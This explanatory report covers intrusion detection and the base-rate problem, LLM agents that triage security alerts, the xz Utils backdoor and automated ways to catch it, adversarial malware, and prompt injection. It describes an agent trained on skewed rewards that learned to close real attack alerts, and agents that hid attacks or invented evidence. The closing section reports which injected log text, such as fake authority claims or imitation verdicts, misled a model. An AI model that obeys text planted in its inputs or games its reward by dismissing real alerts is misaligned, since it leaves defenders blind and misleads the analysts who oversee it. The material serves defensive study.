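### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks rose sharply soon after the period in which Mosk counted exploited flaws. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

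Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the October pace was at least eight times as high. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the total also includes some that did not. On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

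These reports don't contradict Mosk. The count of exploited flaws covers those published by the end of May, each tracked for three months, so it stops in August. It also includes a flaw only once, whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand, so attacks could increase while the count stayed the same.

The British agency's account suggests that most of the attacks did not depend on newly discovered flaws. The agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Good practice includes installing patches, using strong passwords and closing unneeded services, so the statement doesn't show how many victims had left a known flaw unpatched. The Japanese total doesn't separate new flaws from old ones either. Google's threat researchers had reached a similar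 conclusion about attacks earlier in the year.

Defenders' head start in finding new flaws may also be short. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on security tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a comparable model between August and November 2026. Many of the flaws Glasswing had found were still unpatched then.

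## Detecting intruders and the problem of false alarms

Even before a software flaw is fixed, operators may be able to detect attackers who exploit it. Detection can also reveal break-ins that don't depend on a flaw, such as logins with a stolen password. But attacks make up a tiny share of network activity, so even a detector that is rarely wrong can raise far more false alarms than real ones.

### What detectors examine

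A detector may use records of program behavior, such as which files a program opened and which other programs it started, as well as logs of network traffic and logins. Malware detectors also examine program files themselves, ideally before anyone runs them. When something looks suspicious, the detector sends an alert to the organization's security operations center, the team that monitors its computers. An analyst either closes the alert as harmless or passes it on for deeper investigation.

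Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. Once FreeBSD had published its kernel flaw, an operator could have flagged every file-sharing message whose vulnerable field was longer than the 96 bytes the buffer could hold. Such a rule raises few false alarms, but nobody could have written it before the flaw was known. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user, machine or program and flags departures from it. It might have caught the overlong message years earlier, but it would also raise false alarms, such as when an employee works late from a hotel.

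### Ten attacks in a million events

Suppose an organization's computers record a million events a day, and ten of them belong to attacks. A detector flags 99 percent of the malicious events and only 0.1 percent of the normal ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the ten malicious events, but it also flags about 1,000 normal events, so only about 1 percent of its alerts are real.

Let *b* be the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), *t* the share of malicious events the detector flags, and *f* the share of normal events it flags, known as the false positive rate. The share of alerts that are real is

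**b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)**

Half of the alerts are real when b × t equals (1 − b) × f, which means that

**f = b × t ÷ (1 − b)**

In the example, f would have to be 9.9 ÷ 999,990, or about one normal event in 101,000, which is about a hundred times lower than the detector's actual rate. Catching every attack would barely help, because it would only raise the share of alerts that are real from 0.98 to 0.99 percent.

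This argument comes from Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a small office with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, 66 percent of alarms would be real if the detector caught every malicious record, and 58 percent if it caught 70 percent of them. Axelsson thought operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. The evidence for this came from places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

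Estimates of the share of real-world alerts that are false vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites industry reports of 40 to 45 percent and a study with a figure near 99 percent, although that was a qualitative study of analysts' perceptions. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) puts the figure at more than 51 percent of the 17,000 alerts that a typical large organization may receive each week. The estimates probably differ in part because they define "false" differently. A rule that looks for remote-access software works correctly when it fires on a technician's laptop, but the analyst still has nothing to act on.

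### Why laboratory results often failed in use

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organizations used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of promising research. One reason was what they called a semantic gap. The detector reports that an event is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Normal traffic also varies so much that a threshold chosen in the laboratory may work quite differently on a real network.

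A decade later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three of them. In 90 percent of the papers, the data did not fully represent real conditions. In 73 percent, the model benefited from information it would not have in use, for example because it was trained on newer malware than it was tested on. Old public datasets make this problem worse, because researchers already know the data's quirks when they design a new method.

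Kitsune is an intrusion detector that takes 115 measurements of every network packet and feeds them to a group of neural networks. Its test data covered two hours on a small network during a simulated infection. Arp and colleagues tried counting packets and flagging any ten-second period with an unusually high or low count. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this method caught 99.6 percent of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2 percent for Kitsune. Counting would probably miss a quieter infection, but the test was too easy to show that the neural networks were necessary.

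Malware detectors can also mistake signs of where an app came from for signs of whether it is malicious. One detector caught 96 percent of malicious Android apps when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. When all the apps came from Google's store, it caught 85 percent. The web address of Google's store had been one of its strongest signs that an app was harmless.

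In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found a more extreme case with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. It caught 99.9 percent of malicious Windows files at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Canale then removed all the harmless files built with one family of programming tools from MalConv's training data. When these files appeared in the test, MalConv scored many of them so high that any threshold low enough to catch any malware also flagged more than 1 percent of harmless files. A simpler model that used facts about each file's structure still caught 99 percent of the malware.

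Networks change after a detector goes into service. Canale built a simulated company in which a program that nobody had run before was a useful warning sign. When its staff began installing 300 new harmless programs a day, the detector caught 5 percent of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70 percent. Attackers change as well, and Axelsson warned that an attacker could gradually teach an anomaly detector to accept an intrusion as normal.

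### Combining weak signals

One way around the base-rate problem is to stop judging each event alone. An intruder usually has to do several suspicious things, while most innocent oddities happen once. Canale's simulation keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for every person, machine and program. Each suspicious event has a weight *w* and changes the score to

**1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)**

The weight is the detector's score for the event divided by 1 + n/10, where *n* is the number of times a day the rule fires. Suppose an employee's account triggers three rules, each with a score of 0.8, and each rule fires ten times a day across the company. Each event then has a weight of 0.4, and the account's risk rises to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78, which passes the alert threshold of 0.7. If each rule fired a hundred times a day, the three events together would raise the risk to only 0.2. The account's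 risk also halves every six hours, so unrelated oddities don't add up over weeks.

The table compares methods in a simulated company with 200 employees and about 415,000 events a day. The last column shows how many attacks analysts would find if they could tolerate only ten false alarms a day.

| Method | False alarms per day | Attacks found | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
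| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Unusual behavior | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Combined risk scores | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Combined scores with tuned rules and links between accounts, machines and programs | 19 | 71% | 71% |

These results are close to a best case, because the simulated company records everything and can always link an account to its devices. The system in the last row found 97 percent of attacks, but only 30 percent on attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. On real login records from the LANL dataset, Canale's systems found a hired team's attacks only once within the limit. In a company ten times as large, a related method found only about half as many of the attacks within ten false alarms a day. The computation needed per event hardly changed, but there was ten times as much innocent activity for each attack.

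### Language models that investigate alerts

A language model agent can do part of the analyst's job by reading an alert, searching the logs for related activity, and either closing the alert or passing it to a person. The agent benefits from a higher base rate than the detector does. In the example, attacks account for 1 percent of alerts but only one in 100,000 events. But if the agent wrongly closes an alert, that alert may get no further attention, so the agent's mistakes can hide attacks that the detector had already caught.

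In Canale's tests, language models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms they were given. They also closed every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 alerts to five standard kinds of agent, all using the older model GPT-4.1. Every kind missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. A common mistake was to treat an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened, when the agent might have searched the wrong logs or hours. Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions worse. One kind corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

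The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which separates these jobs. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides or requests more evidence. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. With the same model, AIDA missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

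The test was easier than it appears from these figures. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule fired on anything harmless. An agent that forwarded every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2 percent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody told the agents about this shortcut, so the comparison between them is still informative. But it provides little evidence about quieter attacks, and only five of the attack alerts came from other stages of the intrusion.

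*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that missed 14 of 475 real incidents (3 percent) and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27 percent). It roughly estimates that experienced analysts working under time pressure miss 10 to 15 percent of incidents and wrongly escalate 20 to 30 percent of harmless cases. The comparison is loose because the analysts did not work on the same cases.

The next table applies these error rates to the detector in the example, which produces about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones a day.

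| Who investigates the alerts | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The *SIR-Bench* agent | 9.6 | 266 | 3% |
| Language models in Canale's simulation | 5.5 to 6.8 | About 100 | 5–6% |
| AIDA, from Tsegai and colleagues | 9.6 | 12 | 45% |

The calculation assumes that the error rates would stay the same on a different mix of alerts, which is doubtful, especially for AIDA. It also shows why a test with equal numbers of real and false alerts can mislead. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of the 100 were attacks. If an agent wrongly passed on 2 percent of harmless alerts, about two thirds of the alerts analysts received in the example would still be false.

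Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. In the complete system, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, and the model may close others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, the earlier stages detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these would reach analysts regardless of the model. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 from analysts and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new runs, it hid four attacks. The earlier stages were the larger weakness, because the system found only 17 percent of attacks of unfamiliar types.

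Training a model to triage alerts can backfire if the rewards are wrong. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, 0.5 for escalating a real attack and 0 for escalating a false alarm. If an alert has a chance *p* of being real, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* on average and escalating it scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40 percent. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43 to 86 percent of alerts about unfamiliar attacks, up from 36 percent. Canale suspects the rewards caused the increase but could not test this directly.

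### Analysts working with an agent

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, but the trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without the agent, which makes it stronger evidence than a customer survey. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 percent of this gain came from not having to read emails the agent had cleared.

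The figure of 6.5 is for an agent that makes no mistakes, and the agent made none on the 93 emails in the trial's collection. The gain fell to 3.1 times when Bono assumed a queue with more malicious emails and an agent that caught 80 percent of them and was right about 80 percent of the emails it flagged.

Bono also gave some emails false verdicts with plausible explanations to see how analysts would respond to errors. Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed it 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that people should not spend time on cleared emails, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. But the analysts still caught 54 percent of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly cleared, and under Bono's proposal nobody would look at those emails. An organization could instead have analysts check a random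 sample of closed cases without seeing the agent's verdicts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that over-reliance on language models was a central worry among practitioners in security operations centers.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that analysts at a large university used daily to gather evidence and draft reports. Two of the researchers, who worked there as analysts, built the agent. Between late April and July 2026, six other analysts used it on 108 real cases they chose themselves. They kept at least part of the agent's text in 91 percent of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67 percent.

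Most of the disagreements arose because the agent was unsure. It called 40 cases uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of these involved the same kind of network tunnel, which the analysts knew students often set up. The agent had no record of how common this was. In seven cases the agent reported an attack and the analyst disagreed. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgment. In another case the agent invented a web address, which the analyst caught by asking where it had come from.

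The three main users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time, judging by their own estimates of how long the work had taken before. They hardly used the agent until it began attaching screenshots of its sources, which let them check a finding without repeating the search. Nobody independently investigated the cases, so the study doesn't give an error rate and can't show how many attacks the agent and the analyst both missed. The researchers found little documentation of commercial agents beyond marketing material.

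### When to isolate a machine automatically

After a detector finds an intrusion, defenders commonly try to stop it by cutting the affected machine off from the network. But they may know that an attack is under way without knowing which machine to isolate. According to *Cutting the Fuse*, detectors that trace chains of events often return thousands of files, programs and connections without indicating which ones to block.

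Automatic isolation is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let B be the loss that isolation prevents when an alert is real, and C the cost of isolating a machine by mistake. A system should act alone only if the chance that the alert is real is above

**C ÷ (B + C)**

Suppose isolating an infected machine prevents a loss of $30,000. Wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $300 in lost work, so the threshold is about 1 percent. Wrongly isolating a file server that a whole department uses costs $30,000, so the threshold is 50 percent. The detector in the example roughly breaks even on laptops, but only if the organization can tolerate a thousand wrong isolations a day. In practice, each would cost more, because support staff could not reconnect so many machines promptly. For the server, the detector would need a much lower false positive rate, one in 101,000.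 In a hospital or power station, a wrong isolation could also endanger people.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on an alarm, since responding to every one is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A second alarm can greatly strengthen the evidence of an attack. If one event in 100,000 is malicious, and a malicious event is 990 times as likely as a normal one to trigger the detector, one alarm raises the chance of an attack to 1 percent. A second, independent alarm about the same activity would raise it to 91 percent. But alarms are seldom fully independent. An unusually large backup, for example, might set off both a network-traffic rule and a file-access rule. The intruder also keeps working during the wait, so waiting makes less sense against fast automated attacks.

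Organizations can reduce the harm from mistakes by choosing milder responses, such as asking a user to log in again or isolating a laptop for only an hour. They can also prevent a system from acting on its own findings. The agent at the university could look up records but could not close a case, disable an account or disconnect a machine, so a mistaken investigation changed nothing unless an analyst acted on it.

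## The 2024 xz Utils backdoor as a test of automated defense

Intrusion detectors look for people breaking in, but a supply-chain attack delivers harmful code inside an update that an organization chose to install. In 2024 an attacker nearly got such code onto many Linux servers through xz Utils, a set of tools and a library for compressing files. The code was a backdoor, a hidden function that gives access to anyone who knows how to trigger it.

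### How the code got in

xz Utils had a single maintainer, Lasse Collin, and about ten people active in its chat channel, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025). But nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). For more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan did diligent, useful work on the project and eventually became a maintainer, as *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts.

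Fake accounts also pressed Collin to hand over control of the project, including its website, according to Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, writes that Jia Tan could access only what was hosted on GitHub, which included one part of the site. That was enough to distribute the backdoor, because Jia Tan could make and sign the official releases.

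The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use the xz compression library itself, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified OpenSSH to work with the service manager systemd, whose library loads xz. The code hidden in xz therefore ran inside the login service.

The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as two test data files. One was named as a deliberately corrupt archive, a normal file for a compression project to keep. The script that unpacked these files and added their contents to the library was only in the release packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Once installed, the code took over a function that OpenSSH calls when it checks a login key. The attacker could then run commands on the server without logging in, as Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues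 (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, exposed the attack on March 29, 2024, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He had noticed that remote logins used a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 because the hidden code searched slowly through tables of function names. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz's own releases. Few systems had installed those releases by then, and most of the ones that had were running pre-release versions of Linux.

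### When the code stayed inactive

The backdoor worked only when many conditions were met. Freund identified most of them. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) is the source for the last one in the table, the cryptographic check.

| Condition | Who would miss the backdoor as a result |
|---|---|
| The build starts from a release package | Anyone who builds from the public repository |
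| The build makes a Debian or RPM package, for Linux on common 64-bit processors, with the GCC compiler | Many people who rebuild the library by hand to investigate it |
| The running program is the OpenSSH server | A fuzzer or test that runs the compression library alone |
| No terminal type is set | An engineer who starts the server from a terminal |
| Certain debugging settings are off | Some analysts who use debugging tools |
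| An incoming message passes a cryptographic check | Scanners and fuzzers that send messages of their own |

The attacker introduced the memory errors by mistake. Version 5.6.1 included changes meant to remove them, and Jia Tan presented those changes to other developers as ordinary fixes.

### Why a crash is not enough

A crash proves an accidental flaw because no programmer wanted it. A backdoor does what its author wanted, and its instructions may be identical to those of a legitimate feature. A program that runs any command it receives over the network could be a remote administration tool or a backdoor, depending on whether the machine's owner agreed to it. (xz was also in the AI Cyber Challenge final, but contestants there looked for ordinary flaws.)

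Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, ran into this problem when they used a language model to search 120,000 GitHub repositories for malicious code. Their system flagged 1,553. Human reviewers judged 502 of these to be false alarms, many of them legitimate administration tools. They set aside another 487 because the developers openly described them as security research, tools for testing defenses or malware collections. The reviewers relied on these descriptions because they could not tell from the code alone whether the projects were malicious. That left 564 malicious repositories.

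Defenders therefore need other evidence, such as where the code came from, whether it fits the program's purpose, or whether an update makes the program do something new.

### Fuzzing

Ordinary fuzzing had almost no chance of finding the backdoor, because Google's OSS-Fuzz normally builds projects from their repositories, and the xz repository never contained the script that assembled the backdoor. Even so, according to a post on DEV Community, Jia Tan submitted a change to OSS-Fuzz in July 2023 as a precaution. The change turned off ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts. The backdoor later used ifunc to take control.

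Fuzzing can find some backdoors if the tool looks for new behavior instead of crashes. *ROSA* (2025) introduced this use of coverage-guided fuzzing, and Kokkonis and colleagues adapted it to check updates. Their tool, LILY, fuzzes the new version of a program for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system on each input. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of these kinds that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input.

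One test used a real attack on vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, in which a username containing ":)" opened a remote command line. LILY narrowed the 1,407 changed lines to seven suspicious ones. Across 13 programs with backdoors, it raised an alarm in 90 percent of runs on single changes and 83 percent of runs on whole releases. The false alarm rates were 0.2 and 4.3 percent, respectively. At the 4.3 percent rate, a Linux distribution that checked 10,000 harmless releases would get about 430 false alarms, although 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases in the experiment came from two releases of one sound library. Ten of the 13 backdoors were artificial, so the detection rates may not carry over to backdoors written by a determined attacker.

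The researchers did not test xz, and the backdoor's cryptographic check would probably have defeated LILY. Fuzzers get stuck even on checks for a few exact bytes, and forging a digital signature is far harder. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that code no fuzzer can reach might be suspicious for that reason. But in 337 ordinary changes to 12 projects, fuzzing reached only about 32 percent of the changed lines on average, so unreached code is a weak warning sign.

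An attacker could also train LILY to ignore a backdoor by adding its trigger first, without the harmful part, so that inputs containing the trigger look normal. With 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54 percent for single changes and 46 percent for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised false alarms on releases to 18 percent.

### Checking release packages and builds

Comparing the release package with the repository would have exposed the unpacking script as soon as version 5.6.0 came out, weeks before Freund's message. This comparison doesn't require judging what the code does. The release would have passed a signature check because Jia Tan was authorized to sign releases.

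A simple comparison of each release with its repository would also flag a large share of legitimate projects that use the same build system as xz, because they usually add automatically generated scripts to their releases. The attacker hid the change among files of this kind. A better check would regenerate the scripts and report only the differences that remain, but different versions of the generating tools would still cause some false alarms.

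Another approach is to compare the finished programs. Some projects have reproducible builds, so anyone who builds the same source gets exactly the same file. Reproducibility alone would not have caught the xz backdoor, since everyone who used the poisoned package would have got the same poisoned library. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explores a stronger version of this check for the Linux distribution NixOS. The related abstract, *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), proposes building the library a second time from an independently obtained copy of the source and checking that the results match bit for bit.

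The idea is sound, but Debian or Fedora would have had to run the check in its own build system. According to Freund, the script changed the library only in Debian and RPM builds. NixOS uses neither format, so both builds there would probably have been clean and the comparison would have found nothing.

In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) present Foreman, a prototype that records which files each stage of a software build reads. They gave it a rule that the stage compiling xz must not read test files, and it flagged exactly the two files that held the backdoor. However, they wrote the rule knowing how the attack worked and tested it only on xz. The same rule would have raised dozens of false alarms on xz alone if they had applied it to the earlier configuration stage. An attacker who expected such a rule could also hide the code somewhere the compiler is allowed to read.

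### Language models that read source code

A model reviewing the repository could have noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two new test files. That would have been a reason to question Jia Tan, but weak evidence of an attack, since projects accumulate unused files. The release package contained much stronger evidence, a deliberately scrambled script that unpacked test data and ran it as commands. To find it, the model would have had to read the package, including build files that human reviewers often skip.

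Zhao and colleagues give the model only the code around sensitive operations, such as running commands or sending data. This kept the cost of checking all 120,000 repositories to $338. On test sets in five programming languages, the system found 88 to 97 percent of malicious samples, and 93 to 99 percent of its alarms were correct. In the large search, the 502 false alarms were 0.4 percent of the repositories, or 0.8 percent if the self-described security tools also count as harmless. But the researchers had chosen repositories with suspicious signs of popularity, so the rate among ordinary projects could differ.

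These results provide little evidence about xz, where a small piece of malicious code sat inside a large and useful project. The system also missed a sample in which one command ran a separate script containing the harmful code. The xz backdoor hid its contents behind several such steps.

As with known patches, models may recognize malicious code from their training. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues compared packages from before May 2024 with packages released after January 2025, when both models they tested were already out. GPT-4o's detection rate for Python fell from 97 to 91 percent. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 97 to 93 percent for Python but rose from 89 to 93 percent for JavaScript. Memorization therefore seems to explain only a small part of the results. But new malware often reuses old techniques, so the training data may have included code similar to that in the newer packages.

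### Language models that read compiled programs

The compiled library contained the whole backdoor, regardless of which package or script had put it there. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) compared a clean version of the library with version 5.6.0. Their system translates the compiled code back into something like source code, has a model summarize each changed function and rate its sensitivity, and then has a model judge whether the update looks malicious. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini both ranked the backdoor's functions among the five most sensitive of the 79 that had changed. GPT-5 judged the update malicious. GPT-5 mini judged it harmless when working from its own summaries, but malicious when working from GPT-5's.

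The training-data problem is most serious here. GPT-5 came out more than a year after the attack made headlines, and its summaries show that it recognized the library, so it may have drawn on reports that xz 5.6.0 was compromised. GPT-5 mini was probably trained on similar reports and still got its own case wrong, so this training did not guarantee a correct answer. A fairer test would plant a new, similar backdoor in a library with no history of compromise.

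Udeshi and colleagues planted three malicious programs, all simpler than the xz backdoor, in six other projects. GPT-5 mini caught 64 percent of the compromised updates, and 98 percent of its alarms were right. That 98 percent would be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer updates are malicious than the three quarters in the test. The published results imply that the model wrongly flagged roughly 4 to 9 percent of the harmless updates, which would mean 400 to 900 false alarms per 10,000.

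In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (February 2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues asked agents to find backdoors in compiled servers without the source code. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 percent of the backdoors, though the researchers had made no great effort to hide them. Across all models, 28 percent of tests on clean programs produced a false report. In one case Opus 4.6 found the backdoor, which ran commands taken from a network message, but assumed the code belonged to a legitimate feature and moved on.

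Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* show that a model can raise far fewer false alarms and still find nearly as many backdoors. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46 percent of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent and wrongly flagged 17 percent of clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false alarm rate below one in 100,000. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to show that any model is close to that rate. Newer models would probably find more backdoors, but one planted by an attacker as careful as Jia Tan would also be harder to find than those in the test.

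### Watching running machines

A monitor that tracked login times could have detected the extra half second on the first day a server ran the new library. Freund noticed the same delay by chance. But a busy processor, a slow network or a change in security settings can also delay logins, and a monitor would flag those machines too. A distribution could reduce this noise by comparing two machines that are identical except for the update. Even then, the testers would have had to start the login service the way a real server does, because the delay disappeared when Freund ran the same program with a terminal type set.

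If the attacker had used the backdoor, a detector might have flagged the login service for starting a command when nobody had logged in. This should be rare on a healthy server, so a rule against it could be fairly precise. But the rule would have worked only after the break-in, and an attacker who controlled the login service might have been able to interfere with the records. Neither kind of monitoring has a measured false alarm rate for attacks like this one.

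### Judging the contributor

The earliest warning signs were in Jia Tan's behavior. The DEV Community post lists a rapid rise in trust, the change to OSS-Fuzz, and a profile left empty despite 465 contributions. It argues that an automated check would have recommended closer review by mid-2023, about eight months before the attack, though it would not have proved bad intent. But its author chose these signs after learning who the attacker was. Many honest volunteers also reveal nothing about themselves. The main maintainer of radare2, for instance, works under a pseudonym.

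Kokkonis and colleagues cite a machine learning model that flags unusual contributor behavior in a project's history. It detected 15 of 19 attacks, but its false positive rate averaged 10.75 percent. If that rate applies to individual changes, a project with 1,000 harmless changes a year would get more than 100 false alarms. Many of the attacks were also unlike xz because they involved student projects infected with the same worm. Jia Tan mostly behaved like a good contributor, and language models could make such a record much easier to build.

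A suspicious history is therefore better used to choose which changes to review again than to accuse anyone. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several people to review each module, so that no one has to trust a single maintainer. For xz, it might have been enough for a second person to build each release package from the repository and compare it with Jia Tan's. Collin was the only other maintainer, so a project this small would probably need outside help, for example from the distributions that ship its code.

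## Using machine learning for security and securing machine learning systems

A hospital that watches its network for intruders with a trained model is using machine learning for security. If the company that built the model lets only two engineers copy the file containing the model's weights, it is securing a machine learning system, even though the rule itself involves no machine learning. Lahav and Nevo call these activities "AI for security" and "security for AI" in *The AI Security Landscape*. Bug-finding agents and intrusion detectors are examples of AI for security, but safety researchers proposed such tools partly to protect AI systems.

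### The NIST Cyber AI Profile

The US standards agency NIST uses a three-way division in its preliminary draft guidance for organizations, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

| Area | What it covers | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protecting AI systems, their data and the suppliers they depend on | Controlling who can change the model that reads X-rays |
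| Defend | Using AI for defensive work | Having a model sort security alerts |
| Thwart | Preparing for attackers who use AI | Training staff to expect convincing fake emails |

Defend covers defenders' use of AI and Thwart covers attackers' use of it, so a hospital can do much of the work under Thwart without using AI itself. Megas and colleagues treat the areas as overlapping. For example, a model that sorts alerts is itself an AI system that needs securing, and knowing how attackers use AI helps an organization decide what to secure first.

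The guidance is unfinished. The comment period closed in January 2026, and in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project as reviewing comments. The page now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". None of the three areas is specifically about an AI that breaks into computers on its own initiative. Chaver treats that as a separate category and considers it very neglected.

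### Files built to fool a detector

A learned malware detector classifies a file by features that were common in the malicious or harmless files it was trained on. An attacker may be unable to remove the malicious features without breaking the program, but can often add harmless ones.

*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) tested this on a detector that examines which operating system functions a Windows program lists. The detector caught 87.5 percent of malicious programs. The researchers then used a second model to choose 20 functions to add to each malicious program's list, so that it resembled a particular kind of ordinary software. The programs worked as before, but the detector caught only 30 percent of them.

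Commercial products held up better. In tests on VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus engines, altering real files reduced the number of engines that flagged them by 54.5 percent on average. If 40 engines had flagged a file before it was altered, about 18 would still flag it, so the drop does not mean that half the files escaped.

In *PhantomCall* (2026), 5,029 files altered to fool machine learning detectors got past three commercial engines only 14 to 18 percent of the time. One likely reason is that these engines also use other evidence, such as signatures of known malicious code, which the alterations left in place. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also found that most of the ten leading products it tested resisted altered files, though some were noticeably weaker.

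These rates may make the products look better than they are, since the researchers had designed their changes to fool other detectors. A determined attacker can buy the product a victim uses and keep adjusting a file until the product fails to detect it. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products.

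### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model that investigates security alerts reads some text that attackers wrote. For example, a server may record the username from every failed login, so an attacker can enter a sentence as a username and have it appear in the logs without breaking in. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, the attacker has carried out a successful prompt injection.

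In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often misleading text in security logs fools a language model. They generated artificial logs, added misleading text to the malicious entries, and asked GPT-4o mini to label each entry, summarize it or recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious entries. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labeled harmless. False claims of authority and text that imitated a finished verdict worked much better.

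| Misleading text | Task | No defense | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and a fixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to come from security staff | Labeling | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| Claim to come from security staff | Recommending a response | 34% | 11% | 20% |
| Imitation of a finished verdict | Summarizing | 96% | 75% | 38% |
| Average over all tests | | 26.6% | 17.3% | 11.8% |

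Limiting the model to fixed answers performed best on average, but the false claims of authority were more effective against it than against marking the fields alone. Successful injections would also be hard to detect from the summaries, because the model usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it harmless outright. A program that searched summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of them.

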